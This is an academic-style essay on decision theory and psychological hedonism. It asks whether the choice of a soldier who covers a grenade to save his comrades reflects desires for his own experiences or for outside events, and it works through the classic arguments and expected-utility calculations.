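# Are Desires for Experiences or for Events? The Soldier Who Chooses to Die

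## The soldier's choice and the two readings of it

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and wants combine into choices. It represents the wants by a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. The definition allows these numbers to depend only on the agent's own experiences, that is, his pleasures and pains and the way things seem to him, or to depend on events in the world, including events he never hears of. Philosophers argued over which of these people care about long before utility functions were invented, and one of their stock examples is the soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save the people around him.

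A soldier of 25 is with five comrades when a grenade lands among them, and he has three seconds to act. If he covers it, he will certainly die, and there is a 0.9 probability that all five comrades live. If he takes shelter, he will certainly live, but the probability that all five live is only 0.2. In either case, the five either all live or all die.

| | The five live | The five die |
| --- | --- | --- |
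| He covers the grenade and dies | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| He takes shelter and lives | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The probabilities here are the soldier's own estimates, since his beliefs have to explain what he does. On average, he expects 4.5 of his comrades to survive if he covers the grenade and 1 if he shelters, and he covers it.

One reading of this choice is that he saves his comrades to get an experience of his own, perhaps a surge of pride in the last second or relief from the horror of watching them about to die. The other is that he wants them to live, and no further desire explains his choice. The first reading relies on a general claim, *the reduction*, that every desire for an outside event is ultimately a desire for an experience of one's own. The second is the *face-value reading*, on which a desire for an event is a desire for that event itself, whether or not the agent ever learns of it.

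Both sides can agree that the soldier wants the five to live. They disagree about whether this is an *ultimate desire*, a desire for something for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Schwarz's lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrate the difference with someone who wants a hammer in order to hang a picture. Without the desire to hang the picture, that person would no longer want the hammer, whereas a person with a headache usually just wants it to stop. According to the reduction, the soldier's desire for the comrades' survival is like the desire for the hammer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* describes egoists as arguing in a similar way. They grant that people often want to help others, but add that each such desire depends on a more basic, self-interested one that introspection tends to miss.

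Asking the soldier would therefore not settle much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) finds it plausible that he would say he wanted to save the others, or that it was his duty, and that he would dismiss as ridiculous the idea that he acted in his own interest. His answer would be some evidence, but a defender of the reduction expects people to misdescribe their motives, and Schwarz, who does not defend the reduction, accepts that people's true motives often differ from the ones they report.

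### What death does to the case

Most acts of helping leave time for a reward afterwards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln was arguing that everyone is self-interested when he broke off to save some piglets from drowning. When his companion pointed out the apparent contradiction, Lincoln replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them there. His answer is hard to refute because he had the rest of the day to enjoy that peace of mind. He therefore had a reason to save the piglets whether he cared about them or only about his own comfort.

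The soldier will not be alive for the rest of the day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism makes this point about a different argument, that cooperating with others benefits us in the long run. That argument depends on a later gain making up for a present loss, and someone who loses his life has no later gain.

Death does not rule out every explanation in terms of experience. The soldier still experiences the three seconds before he dies. If guilt would have made his life wretched after taking shelter, dying spares him that. He may also expect an afterlife. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* lists a joyful afterlife and a half-second of heroic pleasure among the usual replies to the example. De Blanc's blog post *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009) describes and rejects the boldest version, which holds that anyone willing to die for others expects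 so much satisfaction just before death that it outweighs the rest of his life. Because the soldier dies, something must balance the several decades of ordinary life he gives up, and very few experiences remain that could.

If the soldier covers the grenade, he dies before he can learn whether he saved the others. His experience is therefore exactly the same in the outcome with probability 0.9 as in the outcome with probability 0.1.

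### Preferences, outcomes and expected utility

A *preference* is a comparison between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* roughly defines an agent as preferring A to B when A is more desirable or choice-worthy for that agent. People talk of wanting things, such as tea, but Schwarz points out that a certificate of ownership for a cup of tea locked in a safe would not satisfy anyone who wanted tea. Such a person wants a state of affairs to hold, namely that he drinks the tea.

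An *outcome* is a way things might turn out, and Schwarz requires its description to specify everything the agent cares about. If the soldier cares about the five themselves, the four cells of the table above are four different outcomes. If he cares only about his own experiences, the two cells in the top row are the same outcome, because they don't differ in anything he cares about. So the way we list the outcomes can assume one side of the dispute without argument. It is safer to treat all four cells as different outcomes and assign two of them the same utility if he values them equally.

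That is a decision about the *domain* of the function, the set of things to which it assigns numbers. Let the domain consist of *world-states*, where a world-state is a way the whole world might be, including events the agent never perceives and events after the agent's death. The two readings then become two kinds of function over the same domain:

- An *experience-only utility function* gives equal numbers to any two world-states in which the agent has the same experiences. De Blanc's word for this is "perception-determined", and his example is pleasure minus pain.
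- An *event-based utility function* can give different numbers to world-states in which the agent's experiences are the same. The number of living humans, which de Blanc offers as a contrast, is a function of this kind.

Because of the word "can" in the second definition, an event-based function may count experiences too, so a soldier with such a function may also badly want to live.

To get from wants to a choice, the theory needs probabilities. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, for an act A with possible outcomes o:

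EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain has probability 0.6. She assigns utility 5 to staying dry with an umbrella, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry with her hands free. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, she would rank the outcomes the same way, but taking the umbrella would give 4 and leaving it would give 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. Her choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. We therefore can't predict what the soldier will do just from knowing that he would most like everyone to live and least like everyone to die.

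For the soldier the two sums are:

EU(cover) = 0.9 × U(he dies, the five live) + 0.1 × U(he dies, the five die)

EU(shelter) = 0.2 × U(he lives, the five live) + 0.8 × U(he lives, the five die)

Even before we assign values to the four utilities, the form of the first line separates the two readings. With an experience-only function, the line's two utilities are equal, so it reduces to a single number, the value to him of a life that ends in this way, and the probability 0.9 drops out. The probability can still influence him, but only by changing how the three seconds feel, since a man who is confident that he is saving his friends may die happier than a man who doubts it. With an event-based function, the 0.9 can matter directly, as the chance of getting what he wants.

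### Two meanings of "utility"

Much of the confusion about the soldier comes from the word "utility", which has had two meanings. Bentham, in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, the founding text of classical utilitarianism, defined it as "that property in any object" by which the object tends to produce pleasure or happiness, or to prevent pain. By this definition, utility is a tendency that things have. People soon began using the word for the pleasure itself, and Schwarz reports that until the early twentieth century utility was widely taken to be a psychological quantity, often the agent's degree of pleasure and absence of pain.

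The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, calls this older approach "happiness theory" and its successor "preference theory". He finds happiness theory still present in William Stanley Jevons's economics of 1871. Economists from Vilfredo Pareto onwards, and especially after John Hicks's work of 1939, began with what people prefer and treated the utility function as a convenient mathematical representation of those preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, Frank Ramsey in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 devised the formal tools for representing the strength of preferences. They take preference as basic and derive the numbers from it.

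The two quantities can differ for the same person. The economist David Friedman asks his readers to imagine that they will die in six months and can choose in advance whether to have several months' warning. The warning would make those months very unpleasant, so if utility is happiness, dying by surprise has the greater utility. Friedman thinks many people would still choose the warning, because they have things to say to their families and affairs to put in order. For them, being warned has the greater utility in the modern sense of the word.

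Schwarz, with good reason, uses "utility" only in the modern sense, for the extent to which the agent wants an outcome to obtain. The central rule of decision theory requires a rational agent to maximise expected utility. If utility were pleasure, the rule would require everyone to maximise their own expected pleasure, and a person who gave up some of his own good to reduce other people's pain would break a basic norm of practical rationality. Yet he may have reasoned well from his beliefs and goals to his act. A critic who thinks he went wrong is objecting to his goals, and the theory should leave room for that objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility also notes that the theory does not require selfish preferences, and gives the example of a man who would rather sacrifice his own life than allow his child to die.

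Confusing the two meanings of "utility" also produces a bad argument for the reduction: the soldier maximised his expected utility, utility is pleasure, and therefore he wanted pleasure. The first premise is plausible only in the modern sense of the word, and the second is true only in the old one. We need evidence and argument to decide whether people want anything besides their own pleasure or welfare, and as Schwarz remarks, loose use of a word cannot settle it.

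### Hedonism and egoism

Discussions of the soldier often involve three doctrines with similar names. *Psychological hedonism* is the claim that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and the absence of their own pain. *Psychological egoism* is the wider claim that people ultimately desire only their own good, whatever that consists in. *Ethical hedonism* is the claim that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Bentham held both kinds of hedonism and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, asserted both in the first two sentences of his book. But neither implies the other. An ethical hedonist who counts everyone's pleasure equally could admire the soldier for giving up his own future enjoyment to protect that of five other people.

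The reduction is not equivalent to psychological hedonism or psychological egoism. Hedonism implies it, since pleasures and pains are experiences, but someone could accept the reduction and hold that people also want experiences for qualities other than their pleasantness. Egoism does not imply it, because on some accounts a person's good includes possessing knowledge or virtue, and whether someone has knowledge depends partly on how the world is. An egoist who holds such an account accepts that people ultimately desire something more than experience.

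Rejecting egoism does not require accepting altruism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a madman wants chimpanzees to hold a tea party in a cathedral. He wants this for its own sake and might arrange for it in his will. He desires an event he will never experience, and his desire aims at nobody's benefit, including his own. So the face-value reading is broader than the claim that people sometimes care about one another, though such care is what makes the reading interesting in the soldier's case.

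All the psychological claims are universal, so a single real counterexample would refute them, but an imagined one would not. One can easily imagine a soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death for his comrades' sake, and Schwarz takes this to be enough to show that "utility" in the modern sense does not mean pleasure or welfare. It does not show that any such soldier has ever existed. Psychological hedonists can accept that the man in the story is conceivable and maintain that actual soldiers who cover grenades have other motives, or mistakenly believe that they will be better off. The story can show precisely what these hedonists are committed to, but testing their claims requires evidence about actual people.

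Modelling the soldier's choice therefore starts with the reasons for the reduction, because if one of them is sound, an experience-only function is the only kind worth writing down. The second step is to build the best experience-only account of why he covers the grenade, giving full weight to his last three seconds and the guilt he avoids. The third is to test that account against cases in which events change but experience stays the same, and against research on people who help others or risk their lives. The fourth is to write the event-based function, with numbers for the four outcomes. The last is to interpret the result. A function that ranks dying above sheltering represents what the soldier wants, and whether dying was good for him is a separate question.

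## Arguments that every desire is for an experience

The reduction is a claim about every desire, so an argument for it has to cover them all. Pointing out that people often seek pleasure, or that they enjoy seeing their wishes come true, is not enough.

### The empiricist idea of the good

Bentham opens his book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, by calling pain and pleasure mankind's "two sovereign masters". He does not argue for his hedonism there, but it fits naturally with empiricism, the view that all our knowledge comes from experience. If that is where knowledge comes from, it can seem that anything good in itself must be something that experience presents to us as good. The reasoning then goes:

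1. If a thing is good for its own sake, we must be able to find it good in experience.
2. What we find good in experience is pleasure, or relief from pain.
3. People want for its own sake only what they find good.
4. So people want for their own sake only pleasure and relief from pain.

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), tried to support a conclusion of this kind with evidence. He thought that nobody can prove a claim about ultimate ends in the ordinary way, but that facts can still bear on it. He argued that just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, the only evidence that a thing is desirable is that people desire it. Mill saw that this would make happiness only one of the things worth wanting, and that he also had to show that people never want anything else. People do seem to want other things, such as virtue, and misers want money that they never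 mean to spend. Mill replied that people first want such things as means to happiness, and that through long association the things become parts of their happiness. He went further, claiming that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are "two different modes of naming the same psychological fact".

Mill presented this as an observation that anyone can check by practised attention to his own mind and to other people. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness, desire and will* compares his method to the usual defence of induction, where the only evidence that we should reason from past cases to future ones is that we accept on reflection that we should. Such an appeal is only as good as what we find on reflection, and Mill's wording covers two different observations. He writes that we desire a thing in proportion as the *idea* of it is pleasant, where the pleasure comes from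 thinking about the thing now. He also writes that people desire virtue because the *consciousness* of it is a pleasure, and that pleasure comes from having it. The soldier may well find the thought of his comrades alive pleasant and the thought of them dead unbearable. The face-value reading allows for that, since such feelings may simply be part of wanting them to live. The reduction requires the second claim, that he wants their survival for the sake of being conscious of it, even though he never will be.

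Mill's phrase "part of happiness" has the same problem. If the survival of the five can itself be part of the soldier's happiness, then his happiness includes an event he never experiences, and Mill's doctrine no longer supports the claim that every desire is for an experience. If only his awareness of their survival can be a part, then the soldier gets none of that happiness. The comparison with sight also works against the argument. We learn that a tree is visible by seeing it, but the tree is not an act of seeing. In the same way, we may learn that something is desirable by desiring it, even if it is not a state of our own minds.

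Mill also conceded that habit can separate will from desire, so that a person of firm purpose acts "without any thought of the pleasure" he will get, even when the pains of acting outweigh it. On this account, a trained soldier might cover a grenade without aiming at any experience. Mill's claim about desire could still be true, but it would not explain the soldier's act.

Korsgaard (1999) argues in *The Myth of Egoism* that egoism needs the premise that only felt satisfaction can be good. She criticises egoism as a principle of reason, on which a rational agent maximises the satisfaction of his own desires, but the difficulty she finds also affects the psychological doctrines. "Satisfaction" has an objective and a subjective sense. If a painter wants a picture of hers to hang in the Metropolitan Museum, her desire is objectively satisfied when it hangs there, whether or not she ever hears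 of it. Subjective satisfaction is the pleasure she takes in knowing or believing that it hangs there.

Korsgaard argues that an egoist who aims at subjective satisfaction has things backwards, because that satisfaction depends on caring about the facts. In a story John Rawls used to tell his classes, the devil offers a choice to a man leaving for war. Either his family will thrive while he hears that they are miserable, or they will be miserable while he hears that they thrive. In both cases he will forget that he chose. To maximise his subjective satisfaction, he would choose the false good news. But that news could please him only because he wants his family to be well, and to satisfy that desire he would have to choose the other option.

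The egoist could instead aim at objective satisfaction. Some desires matter more than others, so he needs a way to weight them. If he weights each desire by how good a reason there is to fulfil it, his principle is to do what he has most reason to do, which is not an egoistic principle. If he weights it by the pleasure its fulfilment would bring, he is back to subjective satisfaction, which ought to depend on how much the thing matters to him. He could also weight it by how intensely he feels it, but this leads to the most felt satisfaction only if satisfaction is always proportional to the intensity of the desire, as Hume asserted. Korsgaard concludes that egoism depends on a particular idea of happiness as the good, which the eighteenth-century British empiricists drew from introspection, and so is not the neutral theory that many social scientists take it to be.

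Tracing the doctrine to its source shows that the first premise of the empiricist argument needs a separate defence, though Korsgaard accepts that this does not make the doctrine incoherent. The empiricist theory of knowledge doesn't provide that defence, because even if we learn everything through experience, we learn about many things besides experience, and we can want those too.

### Four everyday arguments

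Most people who doubt that the soldier acted for others have never read Mill. Joel Feinberg collected the reasons ordinary people tend to give in his essay *Psychological Egoism* (1978). He complained that defenders of egoism seldom offer evidence from experiments or surveys, although they are making a claim about human psychology, and that their arguments often rest on a confusion.

One of these arguments is that whenever I act, I act on a motive of my own, so I am always pursuing my own ends, and therefore always pursuing something for myself. Feinberg replies that the premise is a tautology, true of any possible agent, and that we can't learn from a tautology what people's motives are like. The egoist has to show that all motives are selfish. Whether a motive is selfish depends on what it aims at, which we can't infer from the fact that it belongs to the agent. If having a motive were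 enough to make an act selfish, only an act done without a motive could be unselfish.

The Anglican bishop Joseph Butler had given much the same answer in the eighteenth century, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*. He allowed that people could call every motive "self-love" because it belongs to the self. But they would then need new words to distinguish a man who coolly works out his own advantage from a man who, out of revenge or friendship, "runs upon certain ruin" to harm or help someone else. The soldier and a comrade who dives for shelter both act on motives of their own, but we would still want to know how those motives differ.

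Another argument starts from the pleasure of success:

1. When people get what they want, they feel pleasure.
2. So what they really want in every case is the pleasure, and the thing itself is a means to it.

Feinberg denies the premise, since people often get what they wanted and feel nothing, or feel disappointed. His main objection is that the conclusion would not follow even if the premise were true, because something that always accompanies an action need not be its goal. He borrows a comparison from William James. An ocean liner burns coal throughout an Atlantic crossing, but burning coal is not the purpose of the crossing.

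The premise can seem beyond doubt because we also speak of satisfaction in Korsgaard's objective sense. In that sense, people who get what they want are always satisfied, but only because being satisfied means getting what they want. If the five live, the soldier's desire is satisfied in this sense, but he feels no satisfaction.

The argument from self-deception is harder to dismiss. People often believe they are acting from duty or kindness when they really want praise or the comfort of a good conscience. If we are so often wrong about our motives, perhaps we are wrong whenever we think we have found an unselfish one. Feinberg finds no logical mistake in this argument, and he grants that every apparently unselfish act *might* have a hidden selfish motive. But he argues that going from "often" to "always" requires a great deal of evidence, which he does not think anyone has.

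Defenders of hedonism sometimes appeal to simplicity. They argue that pleasure motivates us in some cases, that we can describe every other case as a pursuit of pleasure too, and that a theory that explains all our motives in one way is better than one that needs several. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on hedonism replies that this shows at most that hedonism is the most unified theory, and that a good theory also has to fit the cases. The same reasoning would support rival theories just as well. We sometimes act to improve ourselves or to live with integrity, and we could describe all our other acts in those terms too. A hedonist's account of the soldier counts as evidence only if it is more plausible than the simpler account that he wanted to save his friends.

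The last argument on Feinberg's list is about upbringing. Parents teach children to behave well by rewarding and punishing them, and this seems to work only because children want pleasure and fear pain. Perhaps, then, adults behave well only for the same reasons. Feinberg agrees that moral education probably needs reward and punishment, but he thinks it succeeds only when it produces people who do the right thing because it is right. A child who learned that the only reason to be honest was to avoid punishment would have no reason to be honest when nobody was looking.

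Mill's account of the miser can be used as another reply, though Mill was defending hedonism. The miser first wanted money for what it would buy, and now wants it even though he does not intend to buy anything. A desire can therefore outlast the purpose that produced it. A recruit may at first look out for the men beside him because his sergeant praises him for it, and years later do so with no thought of praise.

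### Butler's objection and the hedonist's answer

Besides answering the hedonist's arguments, Butler tried to use the pleasure of success as evidence against hedonism. He distinguished *self-love*, a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular affections, such as hunger, ambition, revenge and love of a friend. Out of self-love we seek outside things only as means to an inner state, whereas each particular affection is a desire for an outside thing itself. Butler argued that self-love can't be our only motive, because the pleasures we seek out of self-love arise when we get the objects of our other affections. If we had no more appetite for food than for a stone, eating food would please us no more than "swallowing a stone".

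Stated in steps, the objection is this:

1. People take pleasure in outside things, such as a meal or a friend's success.
2. They would not take pleasure in such a thing unless they already wanted it.
3. So they have desires for outside things that come before the pleasure.
4. So pleasure is not the only thing people want for its own sake.

Feinberg uses this reasoning against Lincoln's claim that he rescued the piglets for his own peace of mind. If Lincoln had not cared about the piglets or their mother, leaving them in the mud would not have disturbed his peace of mind. Feinberg also imagines Jones, whose one passion is to be happy. Jones has no curiosity, is bored by nature, art and sport, finds conversation a waste of time and is unmoved by other people's misery. Feinberg thinks Jones is bound to fail because he doesn't care about anything that might make him happy.

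Some pleasures do not depend on a prior desire. Feinberg himself separates satisfaction from pleasant sensations such as a sweet taste or a hot bath, and someone who had never wanted a sweet taste could still enjoy one. Butler makes a similar exception for pain, allowing in his preface that a person with no affection but self-love could still seek to avoid it. The objection is strongest for pleasures such as pride in a rescue or relief at a friend's escape, which are the ones an egoist has to attribute to the soldier.

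A hedonist can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. The philosopher Elliott Sober (1992) argues that Butler's premises concern what people want, whereas hedonism concerns why they want it. Even if nobody could enjoy a rescue without first wanting the other person to be safe, people might want this only for the pleasure it will bring, not for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same reply, which holds that all our ultimate desires are for pleasure and that we have the others only because we expect their objects to bring us pleasure. The soldier's desire for his comrades' survival would then be real but not ultimate, like the desire for a hammer.

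This answer saves hedonism from refutation but gives no evidence for it. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, rejects two possible defences of Butler against Sober but still finds a use for Butler's objection. It blocks an inference that persuades many people that we want only pleasure for its own sake. For example, it might block the argument from the pleasure of success. If a person feels pleasure at getting something because he already wanted it, his pleasure gives us no reason to think that pleasure was what he wanted.

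### Kusser and Spohn's circle

Sober's hedonist still has to explain how a desire for pleasure gives rise to all the other desires. In decision theory, the natural explanation is that the agent calculates how much to want an event from the pleasure it is likely to bring. Kusser and Spohn (1992) argue in *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory* that this calculation often can't begin, and they present their argument as a translation of Butler into modern terms.

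They begin with the way a person normally works out what he wants. The *intrinsic utility* of a thing measures how much he wants it for its own sake. Its *extrinsic utility* measures how much he wants it for its likely effects, and its *total utility* is the two together. Take their example of two men watching a football match. Let A be a touchdown for the Broncos, and let B be one viewer's joy. If B is the only effect of A that he cares about, then:

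Extrinsic(A) = Total(B) × P(B given A) + Total(not B) × P(not B given A)

Total(A) = Intrinsic(A) + Extrinsic(A)

The calculation runs backwards from effects to causes. He starts with the value of joy and multiplies it by the chance that a touchdown will bring him joy, to find how much to want the touchdown. When he has a choice to make, he continues back to the acts open to him.

For this to work, he must be able to estimate P(B given A) before he knows Total(A). Usually he can. For example, he can estimate how likely a drug is to cure an infection without asking how badly he wants to take it. His wants may lead him to take the drug, but once he has taken it they make no further difference to the infection. Taking the drug therefore *screens off* his wants from the cure, which means that once we know he took it, knowing how strong his wants were doesn't help us predict whether he will recover.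 Our wants affect the outside world only through what we do, so the condition normally holds when the effects we care about are outside us.

Screening off often fails when the effect is a feeling. After the Broncos score, the viewer who wants them to win exults, and the viewer who wants the Redskins to win grows nervous. Each man's feeling is caused both by the touchdown, which reaches his mind through the television, and by his existing desire. The causal path from the desire to the feeling lies entirely inside his head, so no outside event can screen the desire off. In another example, from Kusser and Spohn, a woman was miserable when she became pregnant two years ago but is happy to be pregnant now, because this time she wants a child.

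The viewer therefore can't use P(B given A). He needs the probability of joy given that the Broncos score *and* that he wants them to score to some particular degree x. But x is Total(A), the quantity he was trying to calculate. The most he can do is look for a value of x that agrees with itself:

x = Intrinsic(A) + Total(B) × P(B given A and Total(A) = x) + Total(not B) × P(not B given A and Total(A) = x)

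To illustrate the trouble, suppose joy is worth 10 to him, its absence is worth 0, and he doesn't care about the touchdown for its own sake. The right-hand side is then 10 times the chance of joy, and the solutions depend on how that chance varies with his desire.

| Chance of joy if he wants the touchdown to degree x | Right-hand side | Values of x that fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6, whatever x is | 6 | 6 |
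| 0.2 + 0.05x | 2 + 0.5x | 4 |
| x/10, for x between 0 and 10 | x | every value from 0 to 10 |
| 0.8 if x is below 5, otherwise 0.2 | 8 or 2 | none |

When the chance of joy is 0.6 whatever he wants, the ordinary method works and he should want the touchdown to degree 6. When the chance is x/10, where x is how strongly he wants the touchdown, every degree of desire matches the joy he can expect if he has it. He can't use the value of joy to decide how much to care, because he has no reason to care if he is indifferent and expects no joy, but every reason to be a fanatic if he already is one and expects great joy. The last line covers things people enjoy only if they don't want them too much, and in that case no degree of desire matches the expected joy. Kusser and Spohn expect that several degrees will often match. Even when only one does, the viewer has not derived his desire from the value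 of joy in the usual way, because he had to suppose a strength for the desire before he could test it.

He can't avoid this problem by assigning probabilities to the possible strengths of his own desire and averaging over them. The average would let him calculate exactly how strong the desire should be, and that result would contradict the probabilities he started with. Defining his desire as his expectation of future joy doesn't help either, because his expectation would then affect how much joy he feels. To know how much joy to expect, he would already have to know how much he expects.

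Kusser and Spohn hold that people can enjoy things because they want them and also want things because they enjoy them. This may seem inconsistent, but they reply that "because" has two meanings here. "She enjoys it because she wants it" gives a cause of her enjoyment, while "she wants it because she enjoys it" gives a reason for her desire. On their view, the prospect of enjoyment can give someone reason to keep or drop a desire without being the source of the desire.

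The soldier's last three seconds have the same structure. Suppose he covers the grenade for the relief of knowing that his friends now have a good chance of surviving. How much relief he can expect depends on how strongly he wants them to live. If he wants this independently of the relief, he can estimate the relief without circular reasoning, but then he has a desire for an event that doesn't come from a desire for an experience. If the desire is supposed to come from the relief, he can't work out how strong it should be without already knowing how strong it is.

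A hedonist can point out that the circle doesn't arise for feelings that depend little on what a person wants, such as the pain of a burn, but such pain gives the soldier no obvious reason to cover a grenade. The hedonist can also stop describing the desire as the result of a calculation. Perhaps upbringing and training gave the soldier his concern for his comrades, and it lasts only because it usually brings him pleasure. The circle doesn't rule this out, but this is a claim about what causes and sustains a desire, and a desire sustained by pleasure may still have an outside event as its object.

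The argument also raises a problem for the face-value reading. Kusser and Spohn need only assume that some of the things a person values for their own sake are his own feelings, so their problem also affects a soldier who values both his comrades' lives and his own joy. They think it foolish to keep a desire that one believes will bring no satisfaction, unless one has an overriding reason, such as a moral one. The soldier knows that he will never enjoy his comrades' survival, so by their standard his desire needs such a reason. But an event-based function can give the survival of the five a value of its own, which provides the soldier with a starting point that the experience-only function lacks.

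### The argument from the mind's control of decisions

The reduction has one more defence, which makes no assumption about what people enjoy. De Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* sets it out in order to reject it, and it uses the idea of screening off for a different purpose:

1. The outside world affects a person's decisions only by affecting his mind. Given the state of his mind, nothing else about the world makes a difference to what he decides.
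2. So the input to his utility function is a state of mind and not a state of the world.
3. So when he compares outcomes, he can compare only the experiences he expects to have in them.

The first step is hard to deny, because the soldier's decision depends on what he believes. If he mistakes a harmless practice grenade for a live one, he will still cover it. According to De Blanc, the argument then goes wrong by using "mind" for both the mind making the decision now and the future mind that the person imagines having in each outcome.

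De Blanc describes the person calculating the expected utility of a plan. The whole calculation, including the futures he imagines, takes place in his present mind. If he cares only about his own pleasure and pain, he finds his future self in each imagined future, estimates how much pleasure and pain that self will feel, and ignores everything else. But he could just as easily look at something else in the imagined future, such as how many people have ice cream cones. His preferences would still meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the consistency conditions that allow a utility function to represent preferences among gambles.

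In the three seconds before he acts, the soldier can imagine covering the grenade and five men going home, or covering it and the five dying beside him. His future experiences are the same in both cases, but his present thoughts differ, since he is thinking of living men in one and dead men in the other. A calculation that takes place entirely inside his head can use those thoughts to give the two futures different numbers.

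Feinberg's reply about ownership also applies here. Just as my own motive can aim at something outside me, a calculation in my mind can be about something outside my mind. A doctor who works out a patient's chances in her head still reaches a conclusion about the patient. Some critics of de Blanc also argue that an agent can reason only from its perceptions, but this concerns how the soldier knows about the world, not what he wants to happen in it.

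De Blanc's reply shows only that a mind can base its choices on events it will never experience, and that decision theory has no rule against this. A mind could also calculate pleasure minus pain, and the reply does not rule out that this is the only quantity human beings ever calculate. De Blanc doubts that it is, partly because the soldier's satisfaction before death would have to be enormous.

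## Explaining the soldier's choice by experiences alone

A soldier who cared only about his own experiences might still cover the grenade if the experiences at stake were good or bad enough. We need a scale to work out how good or bad they would have to be.

Suppose one ordinary waking hour is worth 1 unit to the soldier, death is worth 0 because he experiences nothing after it, and a stretch of life is worth the sum of its hours. If he shelters and lives another fifty years, awake for 16 hours a day, he has 50 × 365 × 16 = 292,000 waking hours ahead of him. If they are all ordinary, sheltering is worth 292,000 units whether the five live or die. Covering the grenade is worth only whatever he feels in the last three seconds. We can close this gap using experiences alone by supposing that covering the grenade gives him a very good experience, or that the years after sheltering would be much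 worse.

### Satisfaction in the last three seconds

De Blanc's imagined opponent in *The Domain of Your Utility Function* claims that the soldier expects enough satisfaction just before death to outweigh the rest of his life. Three seconds is 1/1,200 of an hour, so to be worth 292,000 units the feeling would have to be

292,000 × 1,200 = 350,400,000

times as intense as an ordinary hour. Even this is generous, because he spends part of the three seconds noticing the grenade and moving towards it, and he is presumably frightened.

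Adding relief to the pride doesn't help. Suppose the soldier is in agony as he watches the grenade lie among his friends, and the agony stops when he moves to cover it. The difference between how the three seconds feel if he covers it and how they feel if he shelters still has to be about 350 million times the value of ordinary experience. Time may seem to slow down in an emergency, but even if the three seconds felt like an hour, that hour would have to be 292,000 times as good as an ordinary one. And if he expected only one more day of life after sheltering, the feeling during those three seconds would still have to be 19,200 times as intense as usual.

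De Blanc doubts that a human brain can register so much joy. He suspects that brains count pleasure and pain in something like unary, the system of tally marks. The number 350 million takes nine digits in ordinary numerals but 350 million strokes in a tally, so the brain would soon run out of room. This is only a conjecture, and he admits that he has no good reference for it. The idea that experiences alone explain the soldier's choice can also be checked against what survivors say, since someone who covers a grenade that fails to explode has had the same three seconds. If the idea is right, he should report that they were worth more than everything else in his life, and he should be very keen to repeat them.

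A defender could reply that the soldier cares less about pleasures the further off they are. Suppose the feeling is 100 times as intense as ordinary experience, so that three seconds of it are worth five ordinary minutes. Then his whole future, after discounting, must be worth less than five minutes to him now. At a constant discount rate, a pleasure would have to lose at least half its value with every three and a half minutes of delay. Someone who discounted the future that steeply would have little reason even to walk to dinner. The defender could say instead that in an emergency the soldier gives the future no thought at all. That may be true of some real soldiers, but a soldier with no time to think about his future would also have little time to look forward to a feeling.

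### Escape from guilt

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism describes a better explanation. Perhaps the soldier believes that he could not bear to live with himself if he sheltered, so that by dying he avoids years of guilt. Let G be the total value to him of the life he would have if he sheltered and the five died, and suppose that his life would be an ordinary one if they survived. Then:

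EU(shelter) = 0.2 × 292,000 + 0.8 × G = 58,400 + 0.8G

Covering the grenade is worth about 0, so covering it is better for him if 58,400 + 0.8G is below 0, which means G is below −73,000. Dividing by 292,000 waking hours, his average hour would have to be worth less than −0.25. That is a bad hour, but only about a quarter as bad as an ordinary hour is good.

This account is far stronger because guilt can add up over fifty years, whereas the joy of the last three seconds had to outweigh fifty years of life. Most people have had hours worse than −0.25, and some people plausibly have a great many of them. The soldier might also be ashamed of sheltering even if the five survived by luck. If shame made that life worth 0 overall, any G below 0 would be enough.

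The threshold is still demanding, because it applies to an average over the rest of his life. Guilt that halved the value of every waking hour would leave G at 146,000 and sheltering at 175,200, which is much better than death. If the guilt eventually lifts and ordinary life resumes, the years before that have to be much worse:

| Years of guilt before ordinary life resumes | The average waking hour in those years must be worth less than |
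| --- | --- |
| 50 | −0.25 |
| 30 | −1.08 |
| 20 | −2.13 |
| 10 | −5.25 |
| 1 | −61.5 |

To test the account against real lives, we would need to know how the average waking hour feels to people with survivor guilt, and for how many years it feels that way. Evidence that such guilt is common, or sometimes terrible, would not be enough, since a person can feel guilty every day and still have a life that is good on balance. A survey in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10 would not be enough either, because we can't tell from a rating of 3 whether the person's experience is better or worse than none. Without measurements of how those hours feel, we can't say how many survivors fall below −0.25. Even those measurements would not be decisive, because the soldier acts on what he expects, and he may overestimate how long his guilt would last.

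Guilt explains why he would rather die than shelter, but not why he dies on the grenade. If death is worth 0 and sheltering is worth less, a death that protected nobody would spare him the guilt equally well. But in his last three seconds he would presumably feel better dying for his friends than dying for nothing, and since the two deaths are otherwise equal in value, a slight difference in feeling is enough to decide between them. So on the best experience-only account, guilt makes sheltering worse than death, and a modest amount of pride makes this death better than others.

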